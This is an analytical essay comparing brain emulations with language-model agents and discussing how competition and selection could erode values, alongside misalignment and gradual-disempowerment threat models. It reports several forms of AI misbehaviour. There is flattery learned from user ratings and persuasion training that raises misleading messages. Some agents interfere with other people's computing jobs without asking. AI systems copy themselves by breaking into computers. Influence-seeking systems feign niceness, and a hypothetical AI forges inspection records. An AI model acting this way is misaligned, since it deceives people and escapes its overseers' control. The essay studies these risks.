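The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much a wiring map leaves out. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. The OpenWorm project, begun in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that crawls but does not learn or find its way by smell and temperature. A newer model, BAAIWorm, also reproduces some simple responses to the senses and a realistic zigzag path. The worm is hard to simulate partly because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses.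 When Francesco Randi and colleagues activated worm neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring.

Maps of larger brains are improving quickly. In September 2026 UKRI announced a map of the 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (*World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*). Microscopists have imaged the whole brain of a young zebrafish in similar detail, but the tracing of its neurons was unfinished in 2025. Models of parts of the fish's brain can predict some of the activity that controls its eyes and reproduce the way it swims along with moving surroundings.

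In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly, according to the brain-emulation foundation Carboncopies. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more modest achievement. The team took the wiring of about 140,000 neurons from an earlier map and used a very simple model for each neuron. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body, but the team used only a few and set by hand how strongly each one affected movement. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. What the virtual fly saw had little effect on what it did, and the model largely left out learning, hunger and hormones.

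Two weeks later, another team showed that a network with a worm's wiring could control a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Worms have no legs, so a virtual fly's convincing walk is poor evidence that its brain model is right. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests that a better test is to check the model for activity known from real flies, such as the pattern that tracks which way the fly is facing.

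Computing power alone doesn't solve this. In late 2025 researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses according to GEN's *Brain simulation*. But the model was of a cortex at rest, and its wiring could not have come from a particular mouse, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. A human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 identified neurons, and by 2025 people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them.

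### What a mouse or a person would cost

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Running twenty electron microscopes for about five years would cost $200 million to $300 million. Correcting the computer's tracing by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, bringing the total to between $100 and $300 per neuron.

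AI has since made much of the correction unnecessary. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the latest methods bring the cost of correction down to about that of the imaging. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the total cost falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a map of a mouse brain would cost about $70 million, and a map of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, about $86 billion. At $100 per neuron, the human map would cost $8.6 trillion.

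Uploads may therefore still arrive, with AI's help, but they would enter a very different labour market from the one Hanson imagined. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each simulated mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more than that, simulating one person's brain would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest AI chips of 2025. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, an uploaded lawyer would cost at least $13,000 an hour to run. Investors have little reason to pay for that if an AI agent can draft the same contract for a few dollars.

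There may be other reasons to make uploads. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether they could supply trusted human thinking while people develop superintelligence, though this would require the uploads to be ready in time.

Some brain researchers now use AI methods. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) reported on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Such a model could predict brain activity well and still be only a simulation, if it produced its predictions by a different process from the brain's.

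### What carries over to language-model agents

In his talk, Hanson separates conclusions that hold for any robot from those that hold only if the robot has a human mind. Any worker that exists as a computer file can travel at the speed of light and last as long as someone maintains it. Cheap copies of any such worker would also bring the fast growth and falling wages he predicts for an em economy.

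These conclusions apply to language-model agents almost unchanged. A company trains a model once, then runs as many copies as it has hardware for, and every copy starts with all the model's skills. An agent can read and write far faster than a person, though it still has to wait for laboratory experiments or a manager's approval. The predicted fall in human wages requires agents that can replace people completely, but many jobs still involve physical work or other tasks that agents do badly.

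The price of machine labour has fallen faster than Hanson's model of ems suggests. He assumed that nobody would know how to edit an em, so running one would get cheaper mainly as hardware did. But engineers can redesign a language model to do the same work with less computing. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (pieces of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. In Hanson's growth model, computer prices fall only by half in two years.

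In 1994 he also suggested that sellers of uploads' work might set prices well above the cost of running another copy, to recover what they had spent on training. AI companies likewise have to recover the cost of training their models. He expected copies of a few hundred people to do most of the work in an em economy, much as copies of a few dozen models already do most of the work that people give to AI.

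### A worker with no minimum wage

The cheapest of the three uploaded lawyers in the earlier example needed $2,000 a year for hardware and wanted $500 more to make life worthwhile. A language-model agent with the same running costs would take all her work, because its owner could charge $2,001 and still make a profit.

The $500 also mattered morally, because an upload who was free to refuse would agree to be copied only if the copy's life seemed worth living. Developers don't ask language models for this consent. That does no harm if the models feel nothing, but if they do feel something, competition could push down the price of their work without anyone checking whether their lives were worth living.

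Ownership has turned out closer to what Caplan feared for ems than to what Hanson hoped. Companies own the models and routinely copy, test and reset them. A model may refuse a request, but its developer has usually trained it to refuse that kind of request. There are small exceptions, such as the ability Anthropic gave some Claude models in August 2025 to end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models had welfare that mattered.

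Agents that own nothing threaten human wealth less than ems would. An em clan could save its wages and gradually come to own most of the economy, as the Savers did. The income from an agent's work goes to people and firms, so any erosion of values would come from competition among those owners, unless agents began to hold property themselves.

Hanson's lenders, who would have looked for capable people with pliable values, have no direct equivalent today either. Investors now fund developers, who can train a model to be pliable instead of finding a person who already is. The pressure towards obedient workers is the same, but it is no longer limited to the range of characters found among people.

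### Human words without human motives

An emulation would inherit all of a person's motives, including those that made it worse at its job. A language model instead learns from what people wrote. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would remember the event or say that it could not.

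A model trained on the writing of millions of people can describe love, art and leisure well without being motivated by them, and its training may reward only the description. If so, competition wouldn't have to remove these motives, because the model never had them. Nobody yet knows how far language models have motives like human ones.

Developers can also change a language model far more than Hanson thought anyone could change an em. His ems had only a few controls, such as switching them on, copying them and running them faster. Further training can change a language model's character in days, so these models are more like Bostrom's redesigned minds than Hanson's ems.

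Replacement also works differently for language models than for ems. Hanson thought an em would grow inflexible after perhaps a century of experience and retire in favour of a younger copy. That copy would come from the same person, so the clan's values would continue. A new language model often comes from a new training run, and its developer may give it a different character from its predecessor's.

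### Who does the selecting now?

Developers make the most direct choices: what a model learns from, which behaviour to reward and which version to release. Buyers influence those decisions with their money and their reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company said that it had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra reward in training, and that this had probably contributed to the flattery.

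That August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. So many users complained that the company quickly restored the old model for paying customers. GPT-4o stayed available a little longer because people were fond of it, regardless of any preferences it may have had. In an em economy, by contrast, an upload's own willingness to make copies would strongly affect how common it became.

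These two cases also show that developers can overrule buyers. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version even though many people had rated its answers highly. It could do so because it gave up little. A developer that gave up a large part of its revenue to keep some quality in its models would be in the same position as the garment maker who wanted to raise wages.

Agents do little of the selecting so far, but their share is growing. An agent that divides up a job may choose which other model to use for each part. Agents also write code and training examples for later models, so their behavior can carry over to those models even if no agent is trying to make successors like itself.

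Developers lose this control over any model that other people can download or steal. In 1994 Hanson warned that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might make millions more and force them to work as slaves. Someone who stole a language model could likewise run as many copies as they could afford and retrain them for any purpose. Many companies give models away, and which altered versions spread then depends on the people who download them.

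### What Hanson has said since

Before *The Age of Em* appeared, Hanson was preparing to study the case where AI comes before uploads. In May 2015 he proposed a three-year project at George Mason University, *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, which the foundation Open Philanthropy later funded. It concerned a world where human-level AI comes from ordinary software tools accumulating steadily and no single group dominates. He planned to collect models of software's costs and productivity and apply them to AI.

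In the proposal, Hanson predicted that ems would arrive abruptly, because half an emulation is worth very little. He expected AI, by contrast, to spread through the economy before it could do everything people can, because it would already be useful below the human level. AI did spread this way, but Hanson also assumed that it would resemble past software, with many tools from many makers. Instead, a few companies trained very large general models, each of which could do the work of many specialised programs.

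In April 2023, when language models were causing widespread alarm, Hanson argued against a pause in AI development in his *Quillette* essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* Like Moravec, he thought of AI systems as humanity's descendants. He thought fearing their values was much the same as fearing that distant human generations will not share ours. He suggested insurance for people worried about their income, which would pay out if robots took most jobs. This is close to his advice to people facing an em economy.

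In his later writing on falling birth rates, he warned that innovation might almost stop once the world's population began to shrink, and he doubted that human-level AI would arrive soon enough to prevent this. By late 2026 that doubt was harder to defend, because AI was already doing a growing share of the research at the companies developing it.

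## What do experiments show about selection and lost traits?

Nobody can run an em economy to see which human traits survive, but experimenters can make simpler things compete and measure what those things lose. In 1967 a University of Illinois group that included the biologist Sol Spiegelman did this with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria.

### A virus in a test tube

The virus Qβ has its genes in a strand of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. Inside a bacterium, the strand needs genes for the virus's protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put the strand in a test tube with a ready-made supply of the enzyme and RNA's building blocks. They wanted to know what would happen if the only demand on the molecules was "the Biblical injunction, multiply".

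The experimenters let the strands multiply for 20 minutes, moved about a twelfth of the mixture to a fresh tube, and repeated this roughly 75 times. Along the way they cut the time in each tube to 5 minutes, so strands that copied slowly left few copies for the next tube.

After the fourth transfer, the tubes produced no more RNA that could infect bacteria. By the ninth, full-length strands had disappeared, and by the 74th the strands had lost 83% of their original length. The short strands multiplied 15 times as fast as the originals because their length alone made copying about six times as fast, and the enzyme also added building blocks to them 2.6 times as quickly.

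This experiment is the plainest evidence in this section that competition can remove whatever doesn't help. But the experimenters had first made most of the genes useless by supplying the enzyme themselves. Similarly, uploads in Bostrom's scenario lose their faculties because specialists supply the same services more cheaply. The strands kept the parts that the enzyme needed to recognise and copy them, however fierce the competition became.

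### Parasites in a computer

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, hoped that evolution inside a computer would produce variety. In his system, Tierra, small programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself, then released it into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). Random errors altered some of the copies. Whenever the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, generally starting with those that were oldest or made the most errors.

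Shorter programs soon appeared. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the university's magazine, *Messenger*.

A program of 45 instructions arose when an error in a longer program turned the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long, and its offspring had no copying routine. These offspring, which Ray called parasites, could still reproduce by running the copying routine of a longer program nearby. If they became too common, many had no host within reach and died, and the hosts then recovered.

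The hosts also evolved defences. Some programs of 79 instructions could resist the parasites, until a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that overcame their resistance. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves and drove the parasites extinct. Some later hyper-parasites shrank to 61 instructions by relying on neighbours of the same kind to reproduce, and cheaters of 27 instructions then exploited that cooperation.

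Competition in Tierra therefore removed abilities from some programs and gave others abilities that Ray had not written. It could also preserve variety. In one test, Ray switched off mutation and started with hosts of 20 sizes. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes were left. When he added a parasite and ran the test for slightly longer, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite's.

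Short programs had an advantage in these runs partly because Ray had chosen to give every program an equal turn on the processor, so longer programs needed more turns to copy themselves. When he gave longer programs proportionally longer turns, this disadvantage disappeared, and programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions took over in the longest runs. When he favoured longer programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

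Selection for speed doesn't always favor simplicity. Extra instructions disappeared when they slowed reproduction and accumulated when they didn't. An em that has to pay for all its computing is more like a program given equal turns, so any faculty that earns nothing puts it at a disadvantage.

### Does this apply to AI?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks selection will shape AI in much the same way. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) starts from Lewontin's conditions, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data, and some systems spread faster because more people adopt or imitate them. Retention doesn't require literal reproduction, so it is enough for a company to copy the behaviour of a rival's model.

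Hendrycks then argues that selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own traits at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. Suppose one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. It will tend to earn more, and other firms will copy it. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably have little regard for people, even if some developers build kind ones.

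The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but consider them very easy to meet. Dogs meet them too, and breeders used selection to make dogs docile. AI developers can foresee some of the effects of a change, borrow improvements from rival systems and redesign a system completely, none of which happens when wild animals compete. Even in a fiercely competitive market, they argue, buyers may want obedient products. They share Hendrycks's fear only for AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce and compete without human supervision.

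The argument continued in *PNAS* in 2026. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which open competition decides. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic faults. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by breaking into other computers.

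Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that people bred dogs successfully for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He also argues that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for a standard way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need such controls.

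Boudry's point about deception holds only if developers ignore how a model performs after its release. OpenAI used customers' ratings to train GPT-4o, and in such cases a model that misleads people successfully can affect the next version. The comparison with dogs also assumes that breeders are free to choose the traits they like. A racehorse breeder may prefer a placid horse but still has to breed from the fast ones. An AI company that depends on its customers may be in the same position.

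### Training a model to win customers

Experimenters can study competition between AI agents by training one model to score higher, by letting agents that never change interact, or by copying the successful agents over many generations. Only the last method repeats what happened in Spiegelman's test tubes.

For "Moloch's Bargain", El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, individually. The models advertised products, campaigned for political candidates and wrote social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model played twenty readers with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

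They tested the trained models on new material and used a larger model to look for misconduct. The table gives the results for models that also learned from comments. The last two columns show how many messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
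| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

A trained model wrote in one advertisement that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another model raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80 in a post about a bombing. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour became more common.

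The abstract makes the effect sound larger than it was. Its figure of 188.6% more disinformation refers to Qwen's social media posts, where the rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

The gains seem to be real, at least in sales. In El and Zou's experiment, people shown pairs of advertisements preferred the trained Llama's version 56% of the time. It is less clear that dishonesty caused these gains. Qwen's advertisements became about 40% more likely to mislead but hardly more successful, while Llama's social media posts attracted more readers and became more accurate.

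The study supports one step in Alexander's argument, that training for success can weaken a value nobody set out to remove. But each model competed only with its own drafts and its earlier self, so the procedure resembles a single round of breeding. Further rounds might make the models more dishonest or teach them better ways to persuade. The simulated readers also couldn't punish a seller who lied, as real customers can by returning a watch case that turns out not to be silicone.

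In 2025 Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where AI assistants shopped for customers and other agents represented businesses. The assistants strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good offer. The agents did not evolve, but if businesses kept whichever sales agents won the most orders, quick agents would replace careful ones, even though customers would be better off with the careful ones.

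### Many agents and one budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each agent served a different person with a single agent that served everyone. In its 77 scenarios, people had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a group food order. In one, four researchers shared an overnight computing budget of 100 million tokens, but their jobs needed 288 million.

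Across the computing scenarios, a single Claude Opus 5 agent completed work worth 64% of the best possible total. Separate Opus 5 agents reached 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. In the food orders and group bookings, a single agent honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Much of this had little to do with ruthless competition. Alexander's rats lose their art because each sect looks harder for food, but many of these agents did very little. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents ordering food often placed the order before another person's request had reached them.

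One result does resemble a multipolar trap. Some agents stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it. An owner who looked only at output might therefore choose agents that interfere, though Paliskara and colleagues did not test this.

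Modest changes fixed many of the failures. When the experimenters added a lead agent with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent, although the largest groups still had trouble. In the clinic, clearer instructions alone raised the share of cases in which separate Opus 5 agents found timely appointments for urgent patients, and new ones for the patients they displaced, from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent managed 84.3%. This suggests that agents can sometimes avoid a bad collective outcome without anything as powerful as Alexander's Gardener. But someone had to write the instructions and make sure every agent received them, which rival companies or countries may not agree to do.

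Agents can also coordinate badly because they are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to split up between options to complete eight jobs. Groups running a model called Sol completed 6 jobs on average. When the experimenters gave each agent a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine got the same number, it fell to 5.12. Different numbers also helped Gemini, but not Haiku, whose agents all kept choosing the same option. Hanson's clans of identical copies might have similar trouble when a job requires them to choose differently from one another.

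### Testing value erosion directly

The agents in *Worse Together* never reproduce, so the study can't show whether considerate agents would die out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* and *Self-Replicating Language Models* come closer to the older arguments because they set up selection among language models.

In a direct test, experimenters would give some agents a harmless habit that lowers their earnings, such as writing a poem after every job. They would then copy agents in proportion to their earnings, round after round. If writing poems slowed the poets' growth as much as art slowed the Patrons' growth, the poets' share of the population should shrink just as quickly. If more of them survived, either the poems were helping in some way or competition was weaker than assumed in the arithmetic. The experimenters could then tax the agents without the habit, or let human owners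 choose which agents to copy, to see whether either change protected the habit.

No experiment described here tests whether competition removes consciousness. There is no reason to think that Spiegelman's RNA or Ray's programs were conscious, and nobody knows whether language models are. To watch a trait disappear over fifty generations, experimenters must measure it in each one. They could count the agents that still described their feelings, but agents might keep describing feelings they no longer had.

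## How does losing values to selection differ from misaligned AI?

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted disasters that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. He listed an AI with the wrong goal separately from the loss of values through evolution.

| Category | Outcome | Some of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Sudden extinction | A badly programmed superintelligence wipes people out |
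| Crunch | People survive but never develop into anything more advanced | A misguided world government stops technological progress |
| Shriek | An advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is desirable | A flawed superintelligence, or a single upload, takes over |
| Whimper | An advanced civilisation gradually loses nearly everything people value | Evolution erodes human values |

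The same faulty goal can produce a bang or a shriek, depending on what is left afterwards. In Bostrom's example of a bang, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The example fits his definition awkwardly, because a bang requires intelligent life from Earth to go extinct, and the calculator would arguably count as surviving intelligent life.

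A whimper can happen without such a mistake. In an appendix, Bostrom suggested that the only way to avoid one may be a singleton, such as a friendly superintelligence. He therefore treated superintelligence as both a danger and a possible remedy. He also thought the evolutionary process might be impossible to stop once it had begun, so decisions in the near future could matter even if the loss took a very long time.

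Dafoe (2018) lists misaligned superhuman AI third, among the acute risks, and value erosion last, as something that could still happen if people escaped the other dangers. Dafoe (2022) again puts value erosion in its own category, separate from control and alignment. But competition plays a part in both dangers. Dafoe (2018) warns that a race between laboratories or countries makes misaligned AI more likely, because safety research takes time and money.

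The two also differ in who gains. A developer who releases a machine that kills everyone dies too, so one who understood the risk would have a selfish reason to avoid it. A firm that gives up a value to win customers is better off, at least until its rivals do the same, so it has an incentive to give up the value even if it understands the problem.

### Christiano's two stories

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes, in two parts, AI failures that look much less like a sudden coup. He assumes that people fail to build AI systems that try to do what their users want.

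Part I is about proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. Trial and error works well when someone can measure success quickly. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find which persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so institutions get better at whatever they can measure. For example, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies raise profits by manipulating their customers.

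People correct the proxies for a while. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand that job to machines that also learn by trial and error. Christiano writes that "People really will be getting richer for a while," so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

Part II is about systems that seek influence. Training tries a vast number of variations on a program and keeps those that score well. A system that sought power for itself would score well, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. From the score alone, the trainers could not distinguish it from a system that was honestly trying to help.

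Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. It might be common, because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while its makers intended one specific goal. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending to have it. If influence-seeking systems became common, they could behave well until a war or a cyberattack made many automated systems fail at once, and people might never regain control.

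Both parts describe misalignment, since in each the AI systems pursue something their users didn't want. But neither requires a single machine to take over the world, and much of Part I could happen in an economy that looked healthy.

### Is this an ordinary problem with employees?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) replied that economists had studied this kind of problem for decades. They call someone who pays for help a principal and the helper an agent. A mechanic who spends two hours on a car may bill for three if the customer can't check. Economists call the extra income an agency rent.

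Hanson expects people's losses to agents' rents and mistakes to grow roughly in proportion to the work agents do for them. If agents do twice as much, people lose about twice as much and still come out ahead. He knew of no research suggesting that cleverer agents are worse, other things being equal. Most models already assume that agents reason perfectly, and the rents in them are usually modest. He suspects that a twelve-year-old king would do better with clever advisers. He argues that anyone who thinks AI will be radically different should have to explain why.

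In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson with examples of child kings deposed by the people meant to serve them. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, who became Richard III. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, was ten when his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that the economic models assume institutions strong enough to punish agents who go too far. One reader objected that the examples are weak evidence unless advisers deposed children more often than adults. The objection is fair, because Hanson's claim is about whether a wider gap in ability makes matters worse.

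Christiano answered that the young king's trouble begins when the king next door gets much cleverer advisers. To keep up, the young king has to leave more and more decisions to his own advisers, until he no longer understands what his kingdom is doing. This reply moves the argument towards value erosion, because competition with his neighbour makes him lose control even if his advisers are as loyal as before.

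Christiano told Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson that he didn't expect enormous agency rents, according to their essay *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). He thought ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems rich as a group. People would probably be richer too, unless there was a conflict, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future. He compared this to China's rise, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

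Suppose people own everything at first and their wealth earns 10% a year. The AI systems that manage it keep a tenth of that return for their own purposes, and people spend half of the rest. People's wealth then grows by 4.5% a year, while the AI systems reinvest all they have at 10% and keep adding what they take from people. After 37 years, people are about five times as rich as they were at the start, but the AI systems control half of all wealth. After a hundred years, people are about 80 times as rich as at the start and control 3% of all wealth. If people reinvested all their income, the AI systems would still control half after about 76 years.

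The arithmetic is the same as for the Savers and the Patrons, except that here the Savers start with nothing and live on rents. The argument works only if the AI systems can keep what they take. Carlier and Davidson note that a system whose owner switches it off after each job may have no way to save.

Carlier and Davidson also found that economists had rarely modelled the situation that worries Christiano. After a long search, they knew of only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They concluded that existing research provides little evidence for or against his stories. Hanson objected that people can complain about the assumptions of any theory.

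Hanson argues persuasively that hiring a cleverer agent doesn't usually make the employer poorer, but Christiano's clarified claim is compatible with that. They disagree more about whether it matters if people end up rich but with little influence, an outcome Hanson has long been prepared to accept.

### The two dangers side by side

The table compares value erosion with the standard case of misalignment, in which one powerful AI has the wrong goal.

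| | Values lost to selection | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| What does the damage? | Competitors that give up a value displace those that keep it | A machine pursues a goal that its makers or users did not want |
| Does any agent have the wrong goal? | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Are people in charge at the start? | Yes, and their machines may obey them throughout | Yes, until the machine can resist correction |
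| Would perfect alignment of each AI prevent it? | No, if the AIs serve owners who compete | Yes |
| Is one dominant AI the disease or the cure? | A possible cure, if it protects human values | The disease |
| What remedy follows? | Agreements, taxes or a singleton that change what competition rewards | Better training and testing, and reliable ways to correct an AI or switch it off |

Whether perfect alignment would help depends on whom each AI serves. An AI perfectly loyal to Alexander's garment maker can only tell him that higher wages will bankrupt him. If every AI served humanity as a whole, the AIs could agree to raise wages everywhere, but each owner would then gain by switching to an AI that served only him.

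Loyal AI could still help by negotiating a contract among all the garment makers and checking that they kept it. If the strategy-stealing argument is right, owners with loyal AI could also compete as hard as anyone while keeping their values to act on later.

Spreading power among many developers protects people from a single misaligned AI, but it also gives selection more competitors to act on. Concentrating power in one AI limits selection but leaves people exposed if that AI is misaligned, which is why Alexander, who feared both outcomes, needed his Gardener to have the right goal.

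Some dangers don't fit clearly into either category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single agent or event to blame. In its example, AI takes over paid work until people can't afford what they need to survive. Much of the remedy would therefore involve how society adopts AI and whether people still have an income, rather than the AI itself.

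### Why did the lorries stop getting brake inspections?

Suppose a haulage firm's AI manager stops inspecting the brakes on its lorries. An inspection costs $20 a trip. Skipping it adds a one-in-100,000 chance of a crash that does $5 million of damage, or $50 a trip on average. The firm expects to pay only $10 of this $50, because the law limits its liability. Rivals have already stopped inspecting and cut their prices by $10 a trip.

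In one version of the story, the owner tells the AI that he wants safe lorries. The AI accurately reports that the firm will lose its customers within a year if it keeps inspecting, so the owner reluctantly tells it to stop. The AI has done nothing wrong, and replacing it would not help. If the AI refused to cut inspections, the firm would close and its customers would go to hauliers with worse brakes. A law could solve the problem by making every haulier inspect, or by making hauliers pay for all the damage they cause, so that skipping an inspection would save a firm $20 but cost it $50.

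In another version, the owner told the AI to keep the firm's market share at the lowest possible cost and to maintain a perfect inspection record. The AI fills in records for inspections that never took place. The owner would gladly have paid the $20 and is horrified to find out. A law requiring inspections doesn't help, because according to the records the firm has obeyed it. The owner needs a better way to tell the AI what he wants and a way to check what it does.

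One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine that the rivals disappear. The reluctant owner would then bring back the inspections at once, but the AI that forges records would keep forging them, because a forged inspection still costs less than a real one.

Real cases could easily involve both misalignment and selection. Suppose some owners spend $5 a trip checking their AI's work and others don't check. The owners who don't check can charge less, so they win customers, and other firms buy the AI that seems to have made those owners successful. A fault in the AI started the forgery, but competition spread it. To stop it, an inspector would have to check the lorries as well as the records at every firm.

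### Training is selection, and profit is a proxy

Competition can also affect how developers build AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that competition can lead AI companies to invest less in responsible development. Developers who all care about safety may still release systems sooner than they would like. If ten developers each accept an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10%.

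A user may face the same pressure. Carlier and Davidson suggest that a leader at war might rely on an AI despite knowing that it could be catastrophic. The leader gets the military advantage but bears only part of the risk, so the choice can make sense for one country even if it is terrible for humanity.

Christiano stresses that training also works by selection, and compares it to competitive economies and natural ecosystems. His worry about influence-seekers applies whether the trial and error happens inside one computer or across an economy where engineers keep adjusting automated companies. Training keeps whatever scores highest, much as selection in Spiegelman's test tubes kept whatever copied itself fastest. In both cases the result may differ from what the people in charge intended.

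Training an AI is closer to breeding than to competition in the wild, because developers choose what to reward and can change it. Christiano adds that developers can fool themselves, because if they give more influence to systems that seem nice, a system that seeks influence will learn to seem nice.

Profit is only a proxy for how well a firm serves its customers, because a firm can also make money by deceiving them. In Part I, better optimisation makes deception increasingly profitable, and any country that slows down to fix this falls behind its rivals. The two accounts then describe the same economy, but people worried about misalignment would say that firms are pursuing the wrong goal, and those worried about selection that firms with better goals have gone out of business.

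History gives some reason to doubt Part I. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, pointed out that people have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder since the industrial revolution, while life has kept improving. Christiano could answer that people could always notice and replace a bad proxy, and that his story is about what happens when they can't. That answer is reasonable, but it makes his view compatible with both past success and future failure.

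### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known later account to combine the two dangers. It cites Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* and Christiano's work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Competition then pushes firms and countries to replace people with AI, and those that refuse fall behind. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might neglect its citizens, as some oil-rich states do. If it paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. This could happen even if every AI followed its instructions exactly, so Kulveit and colleagues describe whole economies and states as misaligned. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this outcome.

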